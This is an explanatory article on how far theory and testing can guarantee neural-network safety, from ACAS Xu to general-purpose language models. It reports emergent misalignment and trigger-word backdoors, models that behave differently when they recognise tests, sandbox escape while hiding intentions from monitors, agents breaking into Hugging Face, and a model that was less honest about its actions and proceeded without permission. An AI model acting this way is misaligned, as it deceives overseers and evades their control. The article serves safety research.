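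The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024, though its obligations take effect in phases. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical threshold and doesn't require a generalisation bound. It doesn't apply directly to aircraft or cars, but their own regulations have to take these duties into account, which is why EASA wrote NPA 2025-07. Article 15 also lists backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, so a provider can meet part of the robustness requirement with measures outside the network.

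### Building the system around the network

Designers can restrict the operational design domain (ODD), monitor the inputs and outputs, and switch to an independent fallback when something looks wrong. The network then doesn't have to meet the whole safety target alone.

Suppose, as in the earlier ACAS Xu example, that the target allows one catastrophic failure in 100,000 encounters. A simple range check hands over every encounter outside the ODD to a conventional fallback program. Inside the ODD, a monitor compares the network's advisories with rules of geometry and rejects, for instance, a turn towards a close intruder. The following rates are illustrative:

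- The network gives a dangerous advisory in one encounter in 1,000.
- The monitor misses one dangerous advisory in 200.
- The fallback takes over in three encounters in 1,000: one outside the ODD, one because of a real error and one because of a false alarm.
- The fallback fails in one encounter in 1,000.

| Way to fail | Calculation | Failures per million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| The network is wrong and the monitor misses it | 0.001 × 0.005 | 5 |
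| The fallback takes over and fails | 0.003 × 0.001 | 3 |
| A shared fault, such as a bad sensor, misleads every part | Allowance | 2 |
| Total | | 10 |

This uses up the budget exactly. Testing the whole system directly would take 300,000 failure-free encounters by the zero-failure rule. Testing the parts separately takes only 3,000 encounters for the network, 600 dangerous advisories for the monitor and 3,000 encounters for the fallback. If each of these limits holds with 95% confidence, all three hold together with at least 85% confidence.

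The multiplications assume independence, meaning that the monitor is no more likely to miss an error in the encounters where the network makes one, and that the fallback is no worse in the encounters it receives than in others. Suppose instead that all the network's errors and all the monitor's misses fall in the hardest 1% of encounters, where the network is wrong one time in ten and the monitor misses half of those errors. Both then fail in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0005 of all encounters, or 500 per million, which is 50 times the whole budget.

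Developers could avoid assuming that the network and monitor fail independently by testing the monitor on the network's errors. But collecting 600 errors takes about 600,000 random encounters, twice as many as testing the whole system requires. Oversampling hard encounters would reduce this number, if developers know which ones are hard. Otherwise, dividing the budget saves testing only when they have another reason to believe the failures are independent.

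Engineers can get a stronger guarantee by proving that the monitor rejects every turn towards a close intruder, because it then blocks that error however often the network makes it. The proof still relies on correct sensor readings and on a rule that accurately defines what is dangerous.

Monitoring is much harder for a camera network. A range check on distances and speeds is exact, but there is no simple formula for deciding whether a photograph is within the operational design domain (ODD). EASA suggests testing a detector on images from inside and outside the expected distribution, but nobody can collect every kind of unfamiliar image. A second network given the same picture may fail because of the same glare or fog. Radar is a better check because it measures distance in a different way, although heavy rain could still affect both the radar and the camera.

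## What changes when the network is a large general-purpose model?

Most of the methods that work for ACAS Xu depend on the network having a narrow task, and a large language model doesn't have one. ACAS Xu chooses among five advisories, and a camera network on an aircraft might only look for dents. A large language model answers almost any request someone can put into words, and as an agent it also runs programs, sends messages and uses websites.

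A computer can run an ACAS Xu network on all of its roughly 600 million test inputs, but a language model with 50,000 possible tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of just 100 tokens. A verifier can check a set of inputs without listing them, as long as the set is defined and there is a property that should hold for all of it. For photographs, researchers define the set by allowing tiny pixel changes. Text has no equally safe kind of small change, since adding the word "not" can reverse the right answer.

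The ACAS Xu lookup table also defines the right answer for every encounter. Nothing similar exists for a request to draft a letter or repair a program, and even simple rules are hard to specify. For example, a locksmith and a burglar can ask the same question about a lock, so no function of the text alone can obey the rule "never help a burglar" and still help the locksmith.

The operating distribution also changes. Users invent new uses, developers connect new tools, and an agent's own actions affect which inputs it receives next. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. During limited internal use, it failed in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. Generalisation bounds for language models don't account for such changes because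 they cover only contexts from the training text or a single narrow task.

### Emergent misalignment

Training on one narrow task can also change a model's behaviour far outside that task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an example they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that gave code with a security flaw, without any comment.

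The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code on more than 80% of new coding tasks, as expected. But it also gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. It claimed that AI should enslave humans and suggested that a bored user look for expired medicines to feel woozy. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned (harmful or contrary to what people intend), compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1. These rates depend on the choice of questions and on the language model that judged the answers, so they don't show how often misaligned answers would occur in ordinary use.

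In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code didn't have this effect. Neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the users in the training data had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues also trained models to comply with harmful requests, and these models did so but did not become harmful in general. The apparent intent behind the training answers therefore seems to matter as well as their content.

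Fine-tuning can also lead to misaligned answers when the training data contains no code or bad advice. Betley and colleagues told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue number sequences, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences without the instruction. The sequences often included numbers such as 666 and 911, and the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, most often when the questions had the same format as the training data.

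In learning theory's terms, nothing went wrong in the main experiment. The model did on new coding tasks what it had done on the training tasks, and a generalisation bound would have covered only coding tasks like these. A network that writes insecure code but is otherwise harmless could fit the 6,000 examples as well as one that is harmful in general. The data don't determine which of the two training finds, just as the two points didn't determine whether the curve was the polynomial or the cosine. No theory had predicted the answer, and neither had safety researchers. *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog post by Intelligibberish, describes a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to foresee the result.

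Implicit bias might explain this. Suppose fine-tuning has to raise a score from 0 to 1 on coding tasks, where two features are active, one of size 3 for harmful answers in general and one of size 1 for insecure code. The smallest weight change that does this is 0.3 on the general feature and 0.1 on the specific one, since 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1. On a question about boredom, only the general feature is active, but the score still rises by 3 × 0.3 = 0.9. Using the specific feature alone would fit the coding tasks equally well, but the weight change would have to be about three times as large.

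Later experiments suggest the same thing. Betley and colleagues review studies that found directions in a model's internal signals that strengthen or weaken the harmful behaviour. One study used a sparse autoencoder to identify a "toxic persona" feature. Fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens this feature, which then becomes active on unrelated questions. Intelligibberish also reports that the general solution reaches a lower loss than the narrow one and is more robust to perturbations. But these explanations came after the fact, and nobody could have predicted the sizes 3 and 1 from the training data.

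*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a different explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the safety training a model received earlier. Erosion may contribute, but it can't be the whole cause. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, which had received no safety training. It gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code. They urge caution about the exact rates for base models, because their test had the models answer in code, where harmful answers and insecure code are hard to tell apart.

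The effect is hard for developers to catch. It was nearly absent in weaker models, so although developers can carry a learning rate over from a small model to a large one, a safety test on the small model wouldn't have warned them about the large one. Stopping training early doesn't look promising, because the insecure coding and the broader misalignment develop together. Betley and colleagues also produced models that misbehave only when the prompt contains a particular word, so these models pass every test that leaves the word out.

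### Guaranteed safe AI

One response is to demand proofs anyway. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that a system is safe, to standards at least as strict as those for critical infrastructure. Their proposal has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
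- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

Suppose an AI system controls a power grid, and we measure a disturbance on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 is a blackout. In the world model, the disturbance grows or shrinks by 1 each minute with equal probability, and ends when it reaches 0. The specification limits the probability of a blackout.

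For a proof, let V be the size of the disturbance divided by 100. V is never negative, it equals 1 in a blackout, and on average it doesn't rise from one minute to the next. By a standard theorem, the probability of ever reaching a blackout is then at most the starting value of V, so a disturbance that starts at 5 causes a blackout at most 5% of the time. Functions like V are called certificates. Finding one may be hard, but checking it only requires reasoning about what happens over a single minute, and the conclusion holds for any length of time.

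The proof's guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the disturbance actually grows with probability 0.51 instead of 0.50, the true probability of a blackout is about 18%, even though the proof contains no mistake.

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), grew out of similar ideas. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, its director, Nora Ammann, proposes modelling languages that can express uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. In the example, a proof that covers every probability from 0.49 to 0.51 would give a limit of 18%, which holds whether the true probability is 0.50 or 0.51. She also proposes monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model. These would be slow to detect small errors, since telling 0.51 from 0.50 takes roughly 10,000 observations, or about a week at one per minute.

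Both remedies work for kinds of error that someone anticipated. Allowing for slightly different probabilities doesn't cover a cyberattack on the grid, and nobody has equations for how millions of people will respond to a persuasive chatbot. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in 2024 that mathematically guaranteeing an AI system's real-world safety is probably infeasible. Earlier that year, Dalrymple and colleagues had been more optimistic, arguing that several lines of research could plausibly yield such guarantees while keeping the systems competitive. This is believable for a grid or a supply chain, which engineers already model, but guarantees for a general-purpose assistant would require a model of society that nobody knows how to build.

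The specification raises a separate problem because people disagree about what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable. Ammann treats this as an open problem and has sought research on how affected groups could deliberate about specifications, and on bargaining methods for combining their preferences. She suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to its probability if the system did nothing. This avoids blaming the system for a blackout that a storm would have caused anyway, but someone still has to define the harmful outcome, and manipulation or bad advice is harder to define than a blackout.

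ARIA has moved away from the original plan. When the programme started in 2024, one of its aims was to build consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks proofs. Ammann now thinks timely international consensus on this is less likely. ARIA also moved £18 million from training AI models for the work to building tools for modelling and proof. According to ARIA (2025), the programme's leaders were more likely than not to reject every applicant for the training money, because they expected many of the required capabilities to arrive soon anyway.

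The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page lists eight new projects, with £22 million in funding, that test whether AI can help produce proofs for real software and hardware, including software that contains AI agents. Formal verification suits this work because a program has a precise meaning and often a written specification, and a small checker can confirm a proof without anyone trusting the AI that found it. But the guarantee covers only the program, not the language model that wrote it or what that model does next.

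### Proofs that use an explanation

A guarantee could instead start from the algorithm that mechanistic interpretability finds inside a network, which is easier to reason about than millions of weights. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested this on single-layer transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers.

With 64 possible numbers and K = 4, there are about 17 million lists. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but for K = 10 there would be about 10¹⁸ lists to run. An explanation of how the network works can shorten the proof. Suppose the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output. A verifier can check the attention part by comparing numbers in pairs, which takes about 4,000 comparisons for any K.

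*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes in general terms a program V(θ, E) that takes the network's weights θ and an explanation E and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The explanation doesn't have to be trustworthy, because a wrong one produces a weak but still valid bound.

A short proof gives a looser limit, because the verifier has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose it leaves out 64 small effects on a score, each of size 0.1 and with no pattern in their signs. Together they typically change the score by about 0.8, but a short proof has to allow for a change of 6.4. Examining each effect would tighten the limit but lengthen the proof. Gross and colleagues call these "structureless errors" and identify the way they compound as a key obstacle.

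They found preliminary evidence that better understanding makes proofs shorter, and that the tightness of the limit measures how faithful an explanation is. However, they couldn't shorten the copying part of the proof much, and their proofs gave no new insight into how the networks work. Their transformers also lacked some standard components of language models. They suggest that future work might estimate typical behaviour instead of proving limits for the worst case.

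### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) develops such estimates, which it calls heuristic arguments. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains their purpose. Suppose a detector C scores how catastrophic each output of a model M is. ARC wants to know the average of C(M(x)) over the inputs x that the model will meet. If catastrophes are rare, random sampling is far too slow, as the zero-failure rule shows. A model more capable than the detector might also find ways to fool it.

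*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The abnormal behaviour would almost never appear in a random sample of today's inputs, but could appear constantly after a change in conditions. Hilton argues that looking inside the model is more promising than running it on more inputs.

ARC's method pushes an approximate probability distribution through the network layer by layer, without running the network on any particular input. Suppose a ReLU unit's input is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its output then has mean 0.399 and standard deviation 0.584. If the next layer adds up 1,000 such independent outputs, the total has mean 399 and standard deviation 18.5. If the total were normal, it would exceed 491 about 3 times in 10 million, and random sampling would need about 3.5 million runs on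 average to find one such case. The true probability is about two and a half times higher because ReLU outputs are skewed, and tracking the skewness removes most of the error.

The estimate assumes that the 1,000 outputs are independent. If all the units had the same input, the total would exceed 491 about 31% of the time. ARC presumes independence until it finds a reason not to, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well ARC searches for such reasons.

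Random networks have little structure to find. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports significantly better estimates than random sampling for wide networks with random weights, and shows that its method can estimate low probabilities. Estimation is much harder for trained networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks, and ARC says that matching random sampling on one with 432 parameters would be "a major research breakthrough", while an ACAS Xu network has 30 times as many parameters.

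The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares two ways to estimate how rarely a small transformer, with one to four layers, picks a given next token. Importance sampling draws more of the inputs likely to produce the token, then corrects for the oversampling. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal signals on ordinary inputs and uses the tail of that distribution to estimate the token's probability.

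Even a perfected method would give only an average-case prediction, because there is no known limit on how wrong a heuristic argument can be. It would still be useful for comparing two models, or for training a model to reduce the estimated probability of catastrophe.

### What developers rely on instead

Developers of large models publish test results in documents called system cards, and they have begun to write safety cases. The usual definition of a safety case, which Anthropic takes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Anthropic would ideally like the argument to establish an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

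AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that for some risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, tests of a model's capabilities are enough evidence of safety while models lack the abilities the harm would require. Much more capable models may need other kinds of evidence. OpenAI faced this problem after its agents broke into the AI model host Hugging Face in July 2026.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not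 cover deployment. The table lists some of the measures and the evidence each could contribute.

| Part | What OpenAI recommends | Evidence it could give |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Remove opportunities to cheat from the training tasks, penalise cheating, and track whether models recognise tests | Rates of misbehaviour on chosen tests |
| Containment | Attack the isolated training environment with versions of the model in training | A search that found no escape |
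| Monitoring | Watch agents live, alert a person and pause the run automatically | A detection rate for known kinds of misbehaviour |
| Investigation | Keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter | An account of past incidents |

This is mostly statistical evidence and evidence from searches for failures, not proof. Statistical evidence is weaker here than for ACAS Xu because the model may recognise a test and behave differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. The measured rate is then 0.1%, a tenth of the real rate, and running more tests doesn't correct it. If the model recognises every test, the measured rate is zero. This is why OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and to halt when that rate passes a set threshold.

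Tests can still stop a bad release. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems on why the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. These results are strong evidence of a problem, but passing the tests would have been weaker evidence of safety.

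OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research. It therefore trains its frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and monitors all internal use of models that have tools. As with the monitor and fallback around an ACAS Xu network, the layers' failure probabilities can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently. A capable model could make several fail together, for example by looking for a way out of the sandbox while leaving its intentions out of the written reasoning that monitors read.

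OpenAI has its strongest models attack the isolation continuously, which can reveal vulnerabilities but can't show that none are left. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that OpenAI restarted its frontier training on 1 October 2026 with additional safeguards. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

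## Which theoretical gaps matter most for deployment?

Developers of large models rely on tests, isolation and monitoring, and theory contributes little to any of them. Researchers have long disagreed about whether this is a problem, and those who think it is disagree about which missing piece of theory would help most.

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for an earlier paper with Ben Recht. Synced (2017) reported that he caused a stir by saying, "Machine learning has become alchemy." He meant that the field depended on tricks that worked well but that nobody properly understood. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, he thought alchemy was fine for photo-sharing services, but that AI had become too important to society to build that way.

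In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Facebook's Yann LeCun called the charge insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions usually come before the theory, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He also thought the demand for guarantees was dangerous. The field had abandoned neural networks for over ten years, he said, even though they worked, because their losses are non-convex and there was no proof that training would converge. LeCun compared this to looking for lost keys under a street light after dropping them somewhere else.

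Rahimi and Recht wanted less theory than LeCun thought. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), they explained that by rigour they mainly meant controlled experiments, and that they weren't asking anyone to slow down. Two examples from their talk also matter for safety, because they showed that changing the order in which a computer adds numbers can lead gradient descent to a very different solution. A third turned out to be an ordinary software bug that rounded one of the Adam optimiser's settings from 0.999 to 1, causing divisions by zero.

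Networks have improved enormously since 2017 without a general theory, as LeCun's examples would suggest. But his examples are about whether an invention works, and an invention can work long before it is safe. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, draws the opposite lesson from the steam engine, that engineers needed a science of steam to prevent disasters. The blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) likens alchemy to cryptography before its modern theory. That comparison suits safety better than the telescope does, because a cipher can work perfectly for its users while someone else reads their messages.

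Simon and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the training and use of large models "remains more alchemy than science", and that it is hard to regulate a technology we can't clearly describe. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) warns that trial and error can introduce unanticipated errors, and *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks* (2024) calls trial and error "no longer sustainable" now that machine learning has spread to fields such as health. Imbue's *Can we develop theoretical explanations for today's AI systems?* (2023) summarises an essay in which Mikhail Belkin argues that safe engineering requires a theory and that finding one is feasible. However, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) says the way large models generalise may defy current theory. None of these general statements identifies a theorem that would make a particular system safe to deploy.

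### Drugs and aircraft

Other industries have managed without complete theories. Aspirin was on sale for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked, and regulators still approve drugs mainly on the results of trials. The first aircraft flew before engineers had a good theory of flight. By this reasoning, developers should test networks thoroughly, release them carefully and learn from experience.

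The statistics of a drug trial are the same as those of a software test. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, the zero-failure rule limits its frequency to about one in 1,000, without any pharmacology. But doctors also have to treat patients who differ from those in the trial, and for that they use models of the body. For example, if the kidneys remove a drug from the blood, its average concentration is the dose rate divided by the rate of removal. A patient whose kidneys work half as well therefore reaches the same concentration as a healthy patient on twice the dose, so doctors can learn about both from a trial of the double dose.

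Aircraft engineers extrapolate in a similar way. The force of the air on a wing grows with the square of the speed, so it is 44% larger at 120 metres per second than at 100. Because engineers know this relationship, tests at a few speeds cover the speeds in between. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says fields such as control theory make it possible to guarantee a very low chance of failure in aircraft and cars. It says machine learning has no equivalent, so a system may fail in a situation nobody anticipated.

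For a small network, a verifier can prove a rule that extends a test result to nearby inputs. Suppose it proves that the gap between an ACAS Xu network's best and second-best scores never changes by more than 2 per unit of distance between inputs. If the network picks the right advisory in a test by a margin of 0.4, it must also pick that advisory for every input less than 0.2 away. Nobody has a useful rule of this kind for a language model, or even a measure of distance between prompts under which nearby prompts need similar answers.

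The case for relying on trials is therefore strongest when a fixed system stays in the conditions where developers tested it. Waymo's crash record on city streets is a good example. The case is weaker for a model that developers keep retraining, since each version is like a new, untested drug. A language model may also recognise a test and change its behaviour, which a drug cannot do.

### Six gaps

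A theory helps with deployment if it justifies conclusions that testing can't. Researchers have suggested at least six areas where such a theory is missing.

In conference slides on safety engineering, Dietterich (2025) stresses the problem of distribution shift. Developers often gather data wherever they can find it, which doesn't guarantee good coverage of the operational design domain (ODD), and learning theory covers only inputs from the training distribution. He gives one death in 10⁸ hours as an acceptable risk for a lorry on a freeway. By the zero-failure rule, showing this takes 3 × 10⁸ hours without a death, or more than three years for 10,000 lorries driving day and night. With a theory of distribution shift, developers could work out how far that record still applied after the lorries moved to different roads, but the guarantee would still cover only typical inputs.

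*Specification* differs from the other gaps because closing it guarantees nothing until someone shows that the network meets the specification. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) lists two parts of this gap: clarifying which values a system should follow, and preventing proxy gaming, in which a system scores well on a measurable stand-in for a goal without achieving the goal. A complete specification would give verifiers something to prove and testers a definition of failure.

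Dalrymple and colleagues, who proposed guaranteed safe AI, want verification that works for the most capable systems. If verifiers could handle networks of any size, developers would get guarantees that hold for every input in a stated set. The proofs would cover only the properties someone had written down, and any proof about effects in the world would also depend on the accuracy of the world model used.

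Rahimi and Recht already worried about whether training is predictable from run to run, and EASA has since made this a certification issue through its objective on the stability of the learning algorithm. Closing this gap would give a guarantee for every network a training procedure might produce, so evidence about one network would carry over to its replacement. But a perfectly repeatable procedure could also produce networks that all make the same dangerous mistake.

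Simon and colleagues want a theory of natural data. With one, theorists could replace Gaussian inputs with the real structure of images or text, and perhaps prove tight generalisation bounds for ordinary networks. But such a theory would describe the data that exist now, and developers would still need to know how the data will change and which rare cases the network gets wrong.

Hoogland hopes to relate the training data to structures inside a model, and those structures to how the model behaves on new inputs. Suppose researchers proved that a model can give a certain harmful answer only when one internal feature is active. A monitor on that feature would catch the answer even if a word no tester had tried triggered it. Proving that the model has no other route to that answer is the hard part. Simon and colleagues point out that interpretability also rests on assumptions that theory has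 yet to justify, for example that features correspond to directions in a network's internal signals and that each feature matters for only a small fraction of inputs. Even with a full account of the mechanisms, people would still have to decide which behaviour is harmful.

### Two different rankings

The table ranks each gap by how much closing it alone would improve the safety argument. The ranks are judgements, and the reasons for them matter more than the exact order.

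| Gap | ACAS Xu network | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|
| Verification at scale | 1st: verifiers can settle rules about single advisories, but not about whole encounters in realistic flight | 6th: few requirements are precise enough to verify |
| Distribution shift | 2nd: real sensors and intruders may differ from simulated ones | 1st: users, tools and the agent's own actions keep changing its inputs |
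| Specification | 3rd: developers have the lookup table and written rules, though some may be wrong | 3rd: nobody can define harm for every possible request |
| Predictability from run to run | 4th: developers can recheck all 186 benchmark properties of a retrained set of networks within six hours | 4th: every new version needs new tests, which are slow and incomplete |
| Link from internal mechanisms to behaviour | 5th: a verifier can work directly from the weights | 2nd: it could show what the model would do outside the tests |
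| Theory of natural data | 6th: developers already have the whole target function | 5th: it would mainly improve forecasts of average performance |

Verification ranks first for ACAS Xu but last for an agent. A proof about whole ACAS Xu encounters would hold for every mix of traffic within the ODD, so it would also remove much of the problem of distribution shift. For an agent, a rule precise enough to verify, such as "never send files to an outside address", is often precise enough for an ordinary program to enforce by blocking the action. Blocking an agent's action usually does little harm, whereas a pilot in a close encounter needs some advisory.

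Distribution shift matters most for the agent because nearly all the evidence about agents comes from tests, and agents are used in conditions that differ from those tests. Understanding the model's internal mechanisms better could help with this by revealing whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Someone who wants proofs instead of tests would reasonably put specification first, since guaranteed safe AI requires a specification.

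### If theory predicted the average loss perfectly

Much of deep learning theory aims to predict the average test loss. If it succeeded completely, developers could calculate the exact loss of any network on the training distribution before training it. This would improve the four kinds of guarantee by very different amounts.

The guarantee for typical inputs would improve most. When a classifier picks the wrong label, it gives the right one a probability of at most ½, so the usual loss, −ln p, is at least 0.69 on that input. A predicted average loss of 0.01 therefore limits the error rate to about 1.4%. The gain would be much larger if the theory also worked for a loss that counts only dangerous errors, because developers could then establish a dangerous-error rate of one in a billion without running 3 billion tests.

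Even when the average error rate is known exactly, a system can do worse than average by chance. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016) points out that a deployed system meets only a finite number of cases, so it can cause much more harm than expected. With an error rate of one in 1,000, about 8% of aircraft would receive three or more wrong advisories in their first 1,000 independent encounters.

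A predicted error rate would guarantee correct output for every input only if it were almost zero. EASA's MLEAP project used about 600 million possible inputs for the ACAS Xu networks. If all inputs count equally, an error rate below one in 600 million has to be zero, so the prediction amounts to a proof. But a predicted rate of 0.1% means 600,000 wrong advisories, and the developers wouldn't know which inputs produce them.

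A theory that predicted the average loss for each training set and seed would be only a partial gain. It would remove the unlucky cases that a generalisation bound allows, but it would not show which inputs a network gets wrong. Two networks that are each wrong on 0.1% of inputs might agree on every input, or they might disagree on as many as 0.2%, which is 1.2 million out of 600 million.

Predicting the network's average loss would hardly change the guarantee for the whole system. The share of encounters with a wrong advisory depends on how the errors cluster, which the average loss doesn't show, and the prediction doesn't cover situations that the network's own mistakes create.

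The field's best-developed predictions, such as scaling laws, mostly help with the guarantee that an ordinary test set already provides best. They are most useful when labels are expensive or failures are very rare.

### What researchers would fund

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists which technical research would do most to make AI reliable and secure. Of the 515 researchers they invited, 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025, and about half of those were academics. Each respondent chose fields they knew and rated the sub-areas within them from 1 to 5 on two statements, one about importance and one about tractability. The importance statement was that solving the sub-area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million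 over two years would bring measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues started with 105 sub-areas, dropped 29 that had too few ratings, and ranked the remaining 76 by multiplying the two average ratings for each.

| Sub-area | Rank | Importance | Tractability | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting how new abilities emerge with scale | 1 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 3 or 4 |
| Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4 | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
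| Detecting hidden or unmeasured capabilities | 6 | 4.38 | 4.25 | 16 |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 13 | 4.38 | 4.00 | 7 or 8 |
| Building verifiable and robust architectures | 45 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 12 |
| Formal verification | 54 | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11 |
| Theoretical foundations of deep learning | 68 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 3 |
| Double descent and overparameterisation | 74 | 2.00 | 3.33 | 3 |
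| Implicit bias of optimisation algorithms | 75 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 3 |
| Optimisation and loss landscapes | 76 | 2.00 | 2.33 | 3 |

Evaluations of dangerous capabilities took six of the top ten places, while three of the classical subjects of deep learning theory came last. The order broadly matches the agent column of the earlier table, with validated interpretability well above formal verification. Oversight of agents also had some of the strongest agreement among respondents, and the later break-in at Hugging Face, in July 2026, is further reason to think it important.

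Theory's low rankings are weak evidence because only three people rated each of those sub-areas. One more respondent giving the theoretical foundations of deep learning full marks on both questions would have moved it from 68th to joint 51st, above formal verification. The tractability question also favours work that pays off within two years, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge may disadvantage long-term research. Respondents disagreed more about verifiable architectures than about any other ranked sub-area, so its middling average comes from a mix of high and low ratings.

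Respondents ranked forecasting which abilities will appear as models grow first, a subject that is partly theoretical. Such forecasts require more than a scaling law for the average loss, and the high rating suggests that respondents wanted theory that predicts specific behaviour. But this rating, too, came from only three or four people.

The survey focused on language models. Its four sub-areas on other systems, including robotics and machine vision, all received too few ratings to be ranked, so the survey offers no evidence about which gaps matter most for a network like ACAS Xu.
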